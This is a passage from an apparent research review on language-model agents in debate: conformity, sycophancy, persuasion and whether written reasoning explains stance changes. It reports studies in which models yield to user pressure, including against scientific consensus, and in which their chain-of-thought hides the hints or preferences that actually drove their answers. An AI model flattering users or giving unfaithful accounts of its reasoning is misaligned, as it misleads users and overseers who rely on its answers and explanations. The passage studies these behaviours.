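That rate probably overestimates the peers' influence. The control is a single call, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some adoption when an agent's answers vary by chance. It can also lead to chance changes being counted as conformity. Suppose peers have no influence and an agent has a 30 percent chance of changing its answer on any call. It will pass the control 70 percent of the time, and in 30 percent of those cases it will change its answer on the next call anyway. If the new answer matches a peer's, the change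 counts as strict conformity. Such matches should be common because the peers are copies of the same model.

Some answers that changed only when agents saw their peers' answers may have changed by chance. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same in the no-peer control, 1,094 (33.4 percent) changed when the agents saw their peers' answers. That is slightly below the rate at which all answers changed in the control, although answers that have survived one test should be steadier than average. A second no-peer call on the same 3,277 answers would show how many change by chance. Without one, it is more cautious to compare the overall rates of change in the two conditions. Seeing peers' answers raised the rate by about 10 points. Even this difference may understate the peers' influence, because seeing that others agree could stop an unsteady agent from changing its answer.

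Another test by Hao and colleagues shows that peers do have an effect. They took 250 cases in which an agent had started with a wrong answer and kept it in the control, and wrote the four peers' answers themselves. Agents chose the correct answer 5.6 percent of the time when no peer gave it and 89.2 percent of the time when three of the four did.

### How much the baseline varies

Language models differ in how often they change position without peers. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 11.91 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.07 percent for Qwen3-Plus, with GPT-4o in between. Hao and colleagues tested each model on the questions on which its own five agents disagreed (141 for DeepSeek and 337 for Qwen), so these figures come from different questions. Still, a gap that wide matters to anyone choosing a model for a simulation.

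Qwen3-Plus changed 47.83 percent of its answers when it saw its peers' answers, far fewer than when it saw nothing, which a simple account of peer pressure would not predict. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have stabilized an otherwise unstable model. In a transcript of that debate, agents would seem to yield to the discussion nearly half the time, although the discussion reduced change overall.

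The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model changes its answer. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions several times. When the prompt included an earlier answer, the model changed 8.8 percent of its answers if asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7 percent if asked to "reconsider this question", perhaps because the second wording suggests that something was wrong. Without an earlier answer in the prompt, two identical calls disagreed 22.4 percent of the time, so showing the model its own answer seems to make it more consistent, much as it did in Qian's probability readings.

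A useful control therefore has to match the debate in model, questions, wording and length. Hao and colleagues had one round of discussion, so their control needed only one extra call. For longer debates, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses a control in which the same agents work on the same questions for the same number of turns without seeing one another.

Agreement needs a control too, because copies of one model may converge without communicating. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model answer a question and then revise twice, either in a debate or alone. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of arithmetic word problems with awkwardly large numbers, 83.5 percent of the agents ended up on the most common answer after debating, compared with 73.0 percent after revising alone. Accuracy was 25.6 percent for a single first attempt and 58.8 percent for the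 group after debate, but the group scored 61.0 percent when each agent revised alone.

In a third version, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, and the group scored 63.2 percent. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated reasoning may have contained some useful arithmetic, so this isn't quite a test of meaningless text. But if the peers' arguments about the actual problem had helped much, debate should have scored higher. Debate scored below solitary revision for all three models on both sets of questions, although the differences for Llama 3.1 8B were not statistically significant. These are small models, and stronger ones may make better use of each other's reasoning.

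### Whether a change was warranted

Agents that took a peer's bare answer ("strict conformity") corrected 349 errors and made 295 new ones. Those that changed only after reading the reasoning ("reasoning-only peer adoption") corrected 146 and made 166. Strict conformity had the better ratio, even though its name sounds like a fault and the other sounds like open-mindedness. Agents that changed their answers with no peers at all had the best ratio, with 727 corrections and 452 new errors.

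These counts depend partly on which answers an agent's peers had. Of the 1,811 answers that were wrong at first and unchanged in the control, nearly half belonged to agents with no correct peer, so following a peer could not have helped them. For a fairer comparison, Hao and colleagues included wrong agents only if they had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. When agents saw only the answers, about 33 percent of the wrong ones moved to the correct answer, while 24 percent of the correct ones moved to a wrong answer. Even without arguments, then, agents were somewhat better at following good answers than bad ones. They may have reworked the problem after seeing the alternatives.

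Adding the reasoning made the agents change position more often, raising the two figures to about 40 and 32 percent, but it didn't make them more discerning. The gap between the figures stayed at 8 to 9 points. It should have widened if the agents were good at weighing what they read, since reasoning gives an agent something to check.

The effect on the group was smaller still. On the 1,040 disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.17 percent in the control and 45.87 percent with the peers' full reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time in both conditions. Compared with the control, the peers' reasoning corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

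Correctness is also an imperfect guide to whether an agent had good reason to change its answer. An agent that sensibly defers to reliable peers will sometimes adopt a wrong answer, and one that follows a derivation full of mistakes may reach the correct one. The counts show whether switching tends to improve accuracy, but not what a particular agent was responding to. The category names don't show this either, because a peer's bare answer can be good evidence and a long explanation can be worthless.

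### Debate as a martingale

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a theoretical reason why discussion might move many agents without making them more accurate on average. They argue that debate behaves as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. For example, a gambler's money in a fair game goes up and down, but it isn't expected to rise.

In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round the agent sees everyone's answers, its own included, and adds one to the weight of an answer each time somebody gave it. Let a be the weight on the correct answer and A the total weight, so that the agent's probability of answering correctly is p = a/A. If c of the n answers it sees are correct, its new probability is

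(a + c) / (A + n)

Suppose the agents that an agent listens to are, on average, as likely to be correct as it is. Then it can expect to see np correct answers. Since a = pA, its expected new probability of being correct is (pA + np)/(A + n), which equals p.

For example, five identical agents might each start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is correct with probability 0.6. On average three will answer correctly, and adding the five answers to each agent's weights leaves the probability at (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6. If four happen to be correct, it rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5. Later rounds start from the changed probability, so a single debate can drift far from 0.6, but the average across many debates stays there.

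The proof depends on the condition about the other agents, which holds when all the agents are identical and everyone hears everyone. The condition can fail when each agent hears only its neighbours in a line or a ring, or when some agents are better than others. In a mixed group where everyone hears everyone, the group's average belief can still be a martingale if all the agents carry the same total weight, even though individual agents' beliefs are not.

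A more important assumption for interpreting a transcript is that agents update by counting answers. A correct answer with a proof attached adds as much weight as a wild guess. The theorem therefore assumes that arguments have no effect of their own, so it can't be evidence that they have none. The result also holds for any option, correct or not, so on an opinion question these idealized agents would have no systematic tendency toward either side.

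Choi and colleagues compared the model with real debates among five agents running on small models. Average accuracy stayed nearly flat over five rounds on several tests. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, began and ended at 80.2 percent on medical questions, but it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent on formal logic. Across seven tests, Qwen averaged 76.9 percent with a majority vote taken before any debate and 73.8 percent with the best form of debate.

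The average can stay flat even when agents respond to the arguments, if good arguments correct some agents and bad ones mislead as many others. This is roughly what happened to the majority votes in the GPT-4o experiment. That experiment also doesn't fully fit the model. According to Choi and colleagues, an agent that only rereads its own answers should be a martingale too, but GPT-4o's accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 36.88 to 42.17 percent in the no-peer control. Presumably it worked through the problems again, which the model doesn't account for.

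Several later papers add what the model leaves out. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents also privately critique what they have read, and if those critiques favour the truth on balance, so does the debate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to report their confidence and to use the confidence of others. An answer then counts for more when the agent giving it is confident, and if confident agents tend to be right, the group drifts toward the correct answer. In their experiments, combining this kind of debate with more varied opening answers beat a majority vote on six sets of questions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a rival theory in which interaction can improve on a vote under certain conditions. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026)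 argues that the result doesn't carry over to creative tasks, which have no fixed list of answers to count, although Choi and colleagues suggest counting clusters of similar responses instead.

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the term "martingale" differently. It starts from the principle that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a rational agent's next update from its current belief alone. A model that reliably ends up leaning further toward a claim it already favors is entrenching itself. Being a martingale is therefore an ideal for a single reasoner, although Choi and colleagues treat it as a disappointing result for a group.

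### Why the two studies find such different rates

Qian's agents kept their first option more than nine times in ten, while Hao and colleagues' agents changed up to half their answers. An obvious explanation is that a model has settled views on Qian's opinion questions but is often guessing at Hao and colleagues' hard factual ones. A model that works through a difficult physics problem twice can easily make a different mistake the second time, whereas a question such as whether university matters more for boys involves no calculation.

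That is probably part of it, but opinion questions don't guarantee stability, as the repeat of Jang and colleagues' Korean survey showed.

The choice of questions explains much of the difference. Hao and colleagues followed up only the one-fifth of their questions that had divided the agents, where a model's answers are least certain. Qian followed up all 50. If the unanimous agents in the GPT-4o experiment had never changed position, the overall rate of change would have been 7.8 percent without peers and 9.9 percent when agents could see their peers' answers. These rates are minimums, because nobody asked the unanimous agents again, but they are much closer to Qian's.

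The models and prompts differed too. GPT-4o is much older than the models in Qian's committees, which also reasoned before each answer. Hao and colleagues encouraged second thoughts by showing each agent its old answer without the reasoning and asking it to reconsider. Qian's prompt discouraged them, since agents could see the full paragraph they had written in defence of their first choice and were told not to change position merely because the program had asked them to report it.

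The two studies differed in all of these ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed. One way to find out would be to ask Qian's opinion questions of agents that initially disagree, and to pair each debate with a run without peers, using the same request to answer again in both.

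## Does the quality of the argument matter, or the pressure behind it?

A peer's message has a conclusion, a speaker and a tone, often a claim that others agree, and sometimes an argument. To find out which of these leads an agent to change its stance, a researcher keeps the conclusion fixed and varies one of the others.

### One counterargument in two settings

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, kept the argument the same and changed the setting. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and several versions of Llama, multiple-choice questions from five collections, and saved each model's answer and reasoning. They then paired each answer with a different answer from another model, the challenger. The first model was right in about half of the pairs, and the challenger in the rest.

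The first model read the challenger's full reasoning either in a conversation, as the user's reply to the model's answer, or in a neutral comparison, where a single prompt contained both answers and asked which was more accurate. On average, models adopted the challenger's answer 56.1 percent of the time in conversation and 43.6 percent in the comparison. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which adopted it 86.0 percent of the time in conversation and 56.5 percent in the comparison. GPT-4o mini adopted it less often in conversation (37.6 percent) than in the comparison (46.1 percent).

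The quality of the argument can't explain the difference, because the argument was identical in both cases. The user's standing may explain it, but in the conversation the challenge also comes last and the request is worded differently, and either could contribute.

Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the user gave and how casually the user spoke. The table shows the average percentage of cases in which models adopted the other answer.

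| How the model meets the other answer | When that answer is wrong | When it is correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison, full reasoning | 31.1 | 55.7 | 24.6 |
| User's reply, full reasoning | 45.2 | 66.4 | 21.2 |
| User's reply, about half the reasoning | 34.3 | 51.9 | 17.6 |
| User's reply, answer only | 16.4 | 31.7 | 15.3 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5 | 64.5 | 22.0 |
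| "The answer should be C." | 75.7 | 92.9 | 17.2 |

Models adopted a challenger's answer more often when it came with reasoning, even if the answer was wrong. Compared with the answer alone, full reasoning raised adoption by 34.7 points for correct challenges and 28.8 points for wrong ones. With the answer alone, models already adopted correct challenges 15 points more often than wrong ones, probably because they were less sure of their own answers when those were wrong. Reasoning widened that gap by only about 6 points.

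The "answer only" reply and the casual assertion "The answer should be C" both give the model a letter and no reason. Models adopted the answer 24.1 percent of the time with the "answer only" reply, which comes with a formal request to assess it alongside their own earlier analysis, and 84.5 percent of the time with the casual assertion. A model might reasonably take the assertion as a correction from someone who has the answer key, but it would still be responding to the speaker's confidence, since there is no argument.

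### Positions a model holds and positions it lacks

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used the strength of the persuader as a rough stand-in for the quality of its arguments, because opinion questions have no answer key. Thirteen assistants discussed 38 topics, from euthanasia to vaccine safety, in Brazilian Portuguese with another model playing the user. The simulated user argued one side for five turns with growing force and never asked for the assistant's opinion. A third model then judged whether the assistant's last reply took a side. Conversations with a neutral user, who explored both sides, were the baseline.

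In 55 combinations of assistant and topic, the assistant took no side at baseline. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, it won the assistant over in 83.6 percent of conversations, compared with 80.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77.3 percent for Sabiazinho-4, the weakest of the three. In another 200 combinations, the assistant leaned one way and the user argued the other. Opus succeeded in 71.0 percent of these conversations, Haiku in 59.3 percent, and Sabiazinho-4 in 58.6 percent.

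Nogueira and colleagues conclude that almost any sustained argument works when an assistant has no position to defend, and that the quality of the argument matters once it has one. Their data support the first claim better than the second. The gap between the strongest and weakest user was 12.4 points when the assistant had a position and 6.3 points when it didn't. If the conversations are independent, the 6.1-point difference between those gaps has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The baselines are also noisy. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the verdict differed in 21 percent of them, so some assistants would have appeared to change sides without being persuaded.

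A broader result doesn't depend on which model plays the user. The median assistant sided with the user on 78.9 percent of topics whichever side the user argued, compared with 50 percent when the user kept asking for its opinion. An assistant might change sides on euthanasia because it finds good arguments for both, but some assistants also gave way to users who argued against the scientific consensus on vaccines, climate change or evolution. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted, mirroring the user in this way on 23.7 and 7.9 percent of topics.

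These figures probably overstate how many stances changed. In the debates, the judge checked whether the assistant conceded the user's points, but in Qian's committees, agents often agreed with a message and still kept their answers.

### When the prompt contains only a head count

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* isolates the effect of numbers by telling each agent what percentage of its peers disagree, but none of their arguments. Agents keep their answer when few peers disagree, switch abruptly around a threshold, and change little beyond it. The threshold is above 70 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash but below 50 percent for GPT-4o mini.

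A curve of this shape suggests pressure that builds until the agent gives in, but Bayes' rule produces the same shape. Suppose each of n peers is independently right with probability q, and k of them disagree with the agent. Each peer who disagrees multiplies the odds against the agent's answer by q/(1 − q), and each who agrees divides them by the same amount:

new odds = old odds × (q / (1 − q))<sup>2k − n</sup>

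If an agent is 90 percent sure of its answer and each of its ten peers is right 60 percent of the time, it should give the opposing answer a probability of 36 percent when seven peers disagree and 56 percent when eight do. It should therefore switch when between 70 and 80 percent of its peers disagree, much as Gemini does. We can't tell from the threshold alone whether Gemini was conforming or weighing evidence. On a question such as whether one values green energy, though, it is doubtful that other people's answers are evidence at all.

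GPT-4o mini's behaviour is harder to justify this way, because when most peers share the agent's answer, the count supports that answer. Perhaps the model never favoured the answer that the prompt attributes to it ("Previously, you answered…"), so a little dissent is enough to bring out its own preference. This would also fit the finding that switching is easier in one direction than the other. On core values, agents that start at "yes" resist opposition, while agents that start at "no" are easy to move, as we would expect if the model leans toward "yes" whichever answer the prompt assigns it.

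A threshold measured on one model in one setting may not carry over to a larger simulation. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) told agents in a network what their neighbours thought, and the effect on the agents' opinions differed substantially between models. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can amplify or even overturn individual models' preferences, and that these effects do not grow steadily with group size.

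*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) varied the number of arguments instead of the number of people. It gave language models neutrally worded questions about 107 American controversies, along with human-written arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon site. The arguments were evenly balanced, three to one, or all on one side. In general, the models' stances shifted with the share of arguments on each side, much as they would if the models were counting arguments.

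But eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument shifted the stance by more than 50 percent. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, it opposed the act every time. When one of the arguments was in favour, it opposed the act only 6.7 percent of the time, although most were still against. An agent that counted arguments would not have shifted so far. The lone argument may have been a good one, or it may have let the model return to a view it already favoured.

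### The case for selective agreement

In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) dispute the impression so far that the agents are easy to sway. The study's preprint, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), named sycophancy as one of the agents' two main characteristics. The published version attributes the agents' convergence to "a structured and asymmetric persuasion process".

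In each simulation, 140 agents running on a small Llama or Mistral model discuss whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. The agents start at different points on a seven-point scale that runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a statement such as "the boat is the same". In each exchange, one agent tries to persuade another, which accepts, rejects or ignores the argument. Accepting moves the listener one step toward the speaker's position, and rejecting moves it one step away.

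The agents nearly always converge, but conformity alone doesn't explain it. A purely conforming agent would accept whatever its partner said, whereas these agents tend to accept opinions more favourable to the statement than their own and reject less favourable ones. In a fuller manuscript with the preprint's title, which averages ten runs, neutral Mistral agents moved a step toward agreement with the statement in 71 percent of exchanges and a step toward disagreement in 7 percent. In a comparison model where agents moved at random, opinions stayed spread across the scale.

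The best evidence against blind conformity comes from a simulation in which all 140 agents initially disagreed with the statement that the boat is the same, 101 of them strongly. The Mistral agents still came to agree with it, even though there was no majority on that side to follow.

However, an agent can accept some arguments and reject others without choosing the better ones. The researchers repeated the debate with the opposite statement, "the boat is not the same", and neutral Mistral agents moved toward agreement in 67 percent of exchanges. Both debates contained arguments on both sides, and the winning side was whichever one the program had used as the statement. These agents seem to favour agreeing, whatever the statement is. Llama agents were more consistent, since they mostly ended up agreeing that the boat is the same and mildly disagreeing that it is different. *Disentangling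 Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) pairs each of its twelve statements with a negated version, which can expose a habit of agreeing.

The simulation that started without any agreement has a similar problem. No agent began above "mildly disagree", so accepting arguments could not have taken anyone past that point. The agents that moved past it must have done so by rejecting arguments against the statement. The program counts each such rejection as a step toward agreement, though a bad argument against a claim is hardly a reason to believe it.

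The same paper also reports that logical fallacies, especially irrelevant points and appeals to credibility, "play a measurable role in driving opinion change". If so, this is a kind of persuasion, but not a response to good reasons. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, though, because the preprint describes its figures for Llama, 72 and 75 percent under the two statements, inconsistently. In one place they are how often fallacious arguments succeeded, and in another they are the share of opinion changes that followed a fallacy. If the second description is right, the figures are little evidence that fallacies persuade. Irrelevant points and appeals to credibility together appeared in roughly three-quarters of the persuaders' messages, assuming the categories don't overlap, so about that share of opinion changes would follow a fallacy even if fallacies had no effect. To show that fallacies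 persuade, or that sound arguments persuade better, a study has to compare the success rates of the two.

### Why a model that never moves is not responsive to reasons

If agents give way too easily, an obvious remedy is to train them to hold firm. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested what else such training changes. They used four sets of questions with known answers and four small open-weight models. After a model had answered, it received one of three messages:

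- **Pressure:** "I think the answer is…", followed by a wrong answer and "Are you sure?"
- **Evidence:** "Here is a reference note:", followed by material supporting the correct answer.
- **User-evidence:** the same material, introduced with "I think".

They measured how often pressure made a model abandon a correct answer and how often evidence made it correct a wrong one. Before any extra training, pressure overturned between 17.1 percent (Qwen3 8B) and 73.6 percent (Llama 3.2 3B) of correct answers, averaged over the four sets. Evidence presented as a reference note corrected between 53.7 and 64.1 percent of wrong answers, while the same material presented as the user's opinion corrected between 40.0 and 55.6 percent. If the models had only been agreeing with the user, the opinion should have corrected more answers than the note. It seems more likely that they treated the note as the more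 reliable source.

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score for resisting pressure and zero for changing its answer when given evidence, while a model that always gives way gets the opposite scores. Neither responds to reasons, because each would do the same thing whatever the user offered. The rate at which a model gives in to pressure therefore can't show on its own whether training has improved its judgment.

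Ma and colleagues trained each model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, in which the preferred reply kept a correct answer under pressure. For three of the four models, this reduced yielding on all four sets of questions, but in 9 of those 12 cases the model became worse at using evidence in at least one of its two forms. The largest decline was for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of fact-checking questions, where its rate of yielding to pressure fell by 32.9 points but its rate of correction fell by 53.7 points with the reference note and 48.9 with the user's version. Training a model to use evidence could also make it yield more to pressure. On algebra problems, this training raised the same model's rate of correction with the reference note by 15.0 points and its rate of yielding by 11.7.

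Training on both goals together still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The two behaviours may be hard to separate because they appear to rely on many of the same neurons. But on questions about obscure people and things, joint training cut Llama 3.1's yielding by 46.9 points and raised its rate of correction by 13.5 points with the reference note and 20.1 with the user's version.

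The term "rational updating" overstates what the evidence messages test, because the material in them always supported the correct answer. A model that copied its answer from any reference note would get full marks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test false or conflicting evidence. A fuller test would include misleading notes, which the model should reject at least some of the time.

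### What else differs between a good argument and a bad one

Better arguments are often longer, which makes comparisons between long and short arguments hard to interpret. In Kim and Khashabi's study, full reasoning was more persuasive than a shortened version, but the shortened version also had gaps, and the prompt told the model that parts were missing. Earlier work had shown that language models prefer longer responses even when the quality is similar. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the five words "The answer should be C" were more persuasive than a page of reasoning.

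Argument quality is hard to separate from fluency in Nogueira and colleagues' comparison of persuaders. A stronger model may offer better arguments, but it probably also writes better prose and adapts more skilfully to each reply. Any of these could explain its success with assistants that already had a position.

An argument's effect can also depend on whether it addresses the question. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, asked five models 30 contentious political, historical and religious questions, with and without short arguments for one side. Llama 3.3 70B agreed on 3.3 percent of questions without the arguments and on 46.7 percent when they appeared as a paragraph. With arguments taken from a different question in the same category, the figure was again 3.3 percent. The content of the arguments clearly affected Llama's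 answers, and a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

Mistral 7B behaved differently. In that format, its agreement rose from 3.3 to 56.7 percent whether the arguments were about the political question at hand or another one in the same category. It fell back only when they came from a different category. Llama's result shows only that the arguments had to be relevant, because Cisneros-Velarde did not compare good relevant arguments with bad ones. Relevance alone may account for a good deal of persuasion. Triedman and Shmatikov cite earlier work in which it was the most important feature of evidence that convinced models.

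Finally, someone has to judge which arguments are better. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenger's argument scored 0.89 points higher than the model's own when the model changed its answer, and 2.58 points lower when it didn't. This is some evidence that quality matters, although the difference between the two cases is only about half the typical spread in the scores. But Gemini may share the models' bias toward long, polished arguments, in which case the correlation would partly reflect that bias.

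The effect of argument quality is easier to isolate in mathematics. A researcher can break one step of a valid proof while keeping the length and vocabulary the same, and can check the flaw without relying on a model's opinion. For a question such as compulsory voting, the nearest equivalent is to have people on both sides rate the arguments before any agent sees them, and to use only pairs where both sides agree on which argument is stronger.

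## Do the reasons an agent writes down explain its change?

People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, even when they answer sincerely. In an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), high school students discussed busing as a way to integrate schools. Each group had three students on the same side and a confederate with persuasive arguments for the other. According to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), most students who had supported busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked the students what their original opinions had been and reminded them that the answers could be checked. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing from the start. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position.

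Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain their own responses may be relying on a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than on a memory of how it came about. Their explanations therefore tend to be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. In an experiment by Maier, subjects had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to turn one cord into a pendulum, and subjects typically found it within 45 seconds of Maier casually setting a cord in motion. Some had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

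The electrician agent's remark about blank ballots could be wrong in the same way. The cause it gives is noticeable and plausible, so it may well be correct. But anyone who had read the teacher's message could have given the same explanation without knowing what happened inside the model.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model can give a biased answer while its reasoning never mentions the source of the bias. The reasoning can have this gap even though the model has it available when producing the answer, which makes it look like better evidence than a later explanation.

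Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions, cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems.

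Later studies planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether the model's written reasoning cited it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) marked the correct answers to some example questions with a black square, then put a square next to a possibly wrong option in the real question. When ordinary models switched to the marked option, the best of them mentioned the square 3 percent of the time. Three models trained to reason at length mentioned it 17 to 35 percent of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, searched the output of open-weight reasoning models for keywords and found that about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts acknowledged a hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. In a simulated debate, the public message corresponds to the answer, so a transcript without the private reasoning would leave out most of these acknowledgements.

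An agent can also mention a cue in its reasoning without admitting that it followed the cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) counted reasoning as a disclosure only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as whether a county board should resettle Afghan refugees, and material that revealed the user's preferences. All 15 disclosed their tailoring less often when the material came from a tool, for instance as a retrieved email, than when the same text was in the user's message. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. When a simulation retrieves memories for its agents, those memories may therefore be among the influences that the agents' reasoning is least likely to disclose.

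These rates counted an answer as following the preference if it took the preferred side, so a model that ignored the material but took a side anyway would match the preference about half the time. The overall rates were 43 to 58 percent. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the material, but some apparent tailoring may still be coincidence.

Another test measured whether the reasoning helps an outside reader detect answers tailored to a preference. GPT-5.6 Luna read transcripts from eight models and scored how much each answer had been tailored. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Access to the reasoning added one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

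### Reasoning that reduces sycophancy and hides the rest

Writing out reasoning can also make a model less sycophantic. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without reasoning after a user or "a Stanford professor" had suggested an answer. On factual questions that Qwen 2.5 7B had originally answered correctly, it adopted the user's wrong suggestion 38.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 8.2 percent with it. For the professor's suggestion, the rate fell from 83.9 to 20.7 percent. Five of the six models improved on this comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8.1 to 17.2 percent for the user's suggestion and from 16.0 to 25.1 percent for the professor's.

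When a model still followed the suggestion, its reasoning tended to obscure the suggestion's influence. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, until the conclusion abruptly switched to the suggested one. On opinion questions, it typically listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out the drawbacks. This is harder to notice, because an agent defending a view it already held might write the same thing. When reasoning led a model away from the suggestion, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion either.

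The style of an agent's written reasoning reveals little about whether it explains the agent's change of stance. Feng and colleagues found almost no difference in length, vocabulary, sentence structure or tone between reasoning written with a suggestion in the prompt and reasoning written without one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that the length of the reasoning does not reliably predict sycophancy in models that handle images as well as text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites an analysis with a similar result for people, which found few systematic differences in language between their explanations of choices that experimenters had manipulated and their explanations of unmanipulated choices.

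### Stopping an agent before it writes

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra and colleagues applied the truncation test to debates. Three copies of one model answered 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, then revised their answers over three rounds, either reading one another's responses or working alone.

Whenever an agent changed its answer, the researchers went back to the point after it had read that round's messages but before it had written anything. They added the opening words of the final answer, so that the model had to name an option next, and recorded the option with the highest probability. If the electrician agent would already choose "support" at this point, it didn't need to write the sentence about blank ballots to switch.

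For Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer already matched the new answer in 65.4 percent of changes that followed a peer's message and 22.3 percent of changes made alone. The figures were 52.4 and 35.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and 48.5 and 12.6 percent for Gemma 4 E4B. So about half or more of the changes in debate needed no written reasoning, while agents working alone needed it more often. For Qwen, the share was 75 to 78 percent on moral trade-offs and questions about ethical frameworks, which suggests that written reasoning may explain changes especially poorly on questions of opinion.

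Two further runs with Qwen replaced the agent's own reasoning with other text. With neutral filler, the difference between debate and working alone remained, at 62.9 against 15.6 percent. With reasoning about a different question, it nearly disappeared, at 52.6 against 48.0 percent. Batra and colleagues conclude that text that only looks like reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But the gap closed mainly because the figure for agents working alone more than doubled. The test includes only answers that eventually changed, and many of the questions have just two options, so anything that makes a model abandon its old answer will produce matches, and irrelevant reasoning may have had that effect.

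A forced answer is also not necessarily a settled decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) warn in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that what looks like a decision in a model's hidden layers may just be the word the model is about to write. Similarly, an agent that must name an option right after reading a peer's answer might just repeat that answer. Among agents that went on to keep their answers, 97 to 99 percent of forced answers matched the ones they kept, which suggests that they don't simply copy. However, their peers presumably agreed with them in many of those cases.

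Feng and colleagues' results can be reconciled with the early timing if reading a message often sets the direction and writing sometimes reverses it. They read the hidden layers of three small models at intervals and found that the models leaned toward the suggested answer before writing anything, and that this pull grew or faded as the models wrote. Some shift during the reasoning was to be expected, because the researchers had sorted the cases by the answers given with and without reasoning, and those answers differed in two of the four groups. In Batra and colleagues' debates, between a third and a half of the changes did not yet appear in the forced answer, and the agent's own reasoning may have contributed to those.

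### The reasoning an agent reads

An agent's own reasoning may come too late to explain its change of stance, but a peer's reasoning comes before the change. Batra and colleagues studied cases in which an agent and a peer disagreed. They showed the agent the peer's full response, only the final answer, only the reasoning, or nothing, and measured the odds of the peer's answer relative to the agent's previous one. For Qwen, the final answer alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8, the reasoning alone by 3.7 and the full response by 7.0.

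On a logarithmic scale, the answer's effect was 0.59 and the reasoning's was 1.31, so the reasoning accounted for 69 percent of the two separate effects combined. The reasoning's share was 60 percent for Gemma, and on questions about values it was 66 to 70 percent for all three models. In the earlier GPT-4o experiment, bare answers prompted about twice as many switches as the added reasoning did, but the results aren't directly comparable because that experiment counted switches and this one measured changes in odds.

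This test shows that the agents responded to more than their peers' votes. It doesn't show whether a flawed argument would have been as persuasive. It also doesn't fully separate an argument from its conclusion, since a peer's reasoning usually makes clear which answer it supports even without the last line.

The same words also had different effects depending on how they were labelled. In one experiment, Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on the agent's own previous response and the peer's. In another, they described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The table shows the factor by which each change multiplied the odds of the answer that the text supported.

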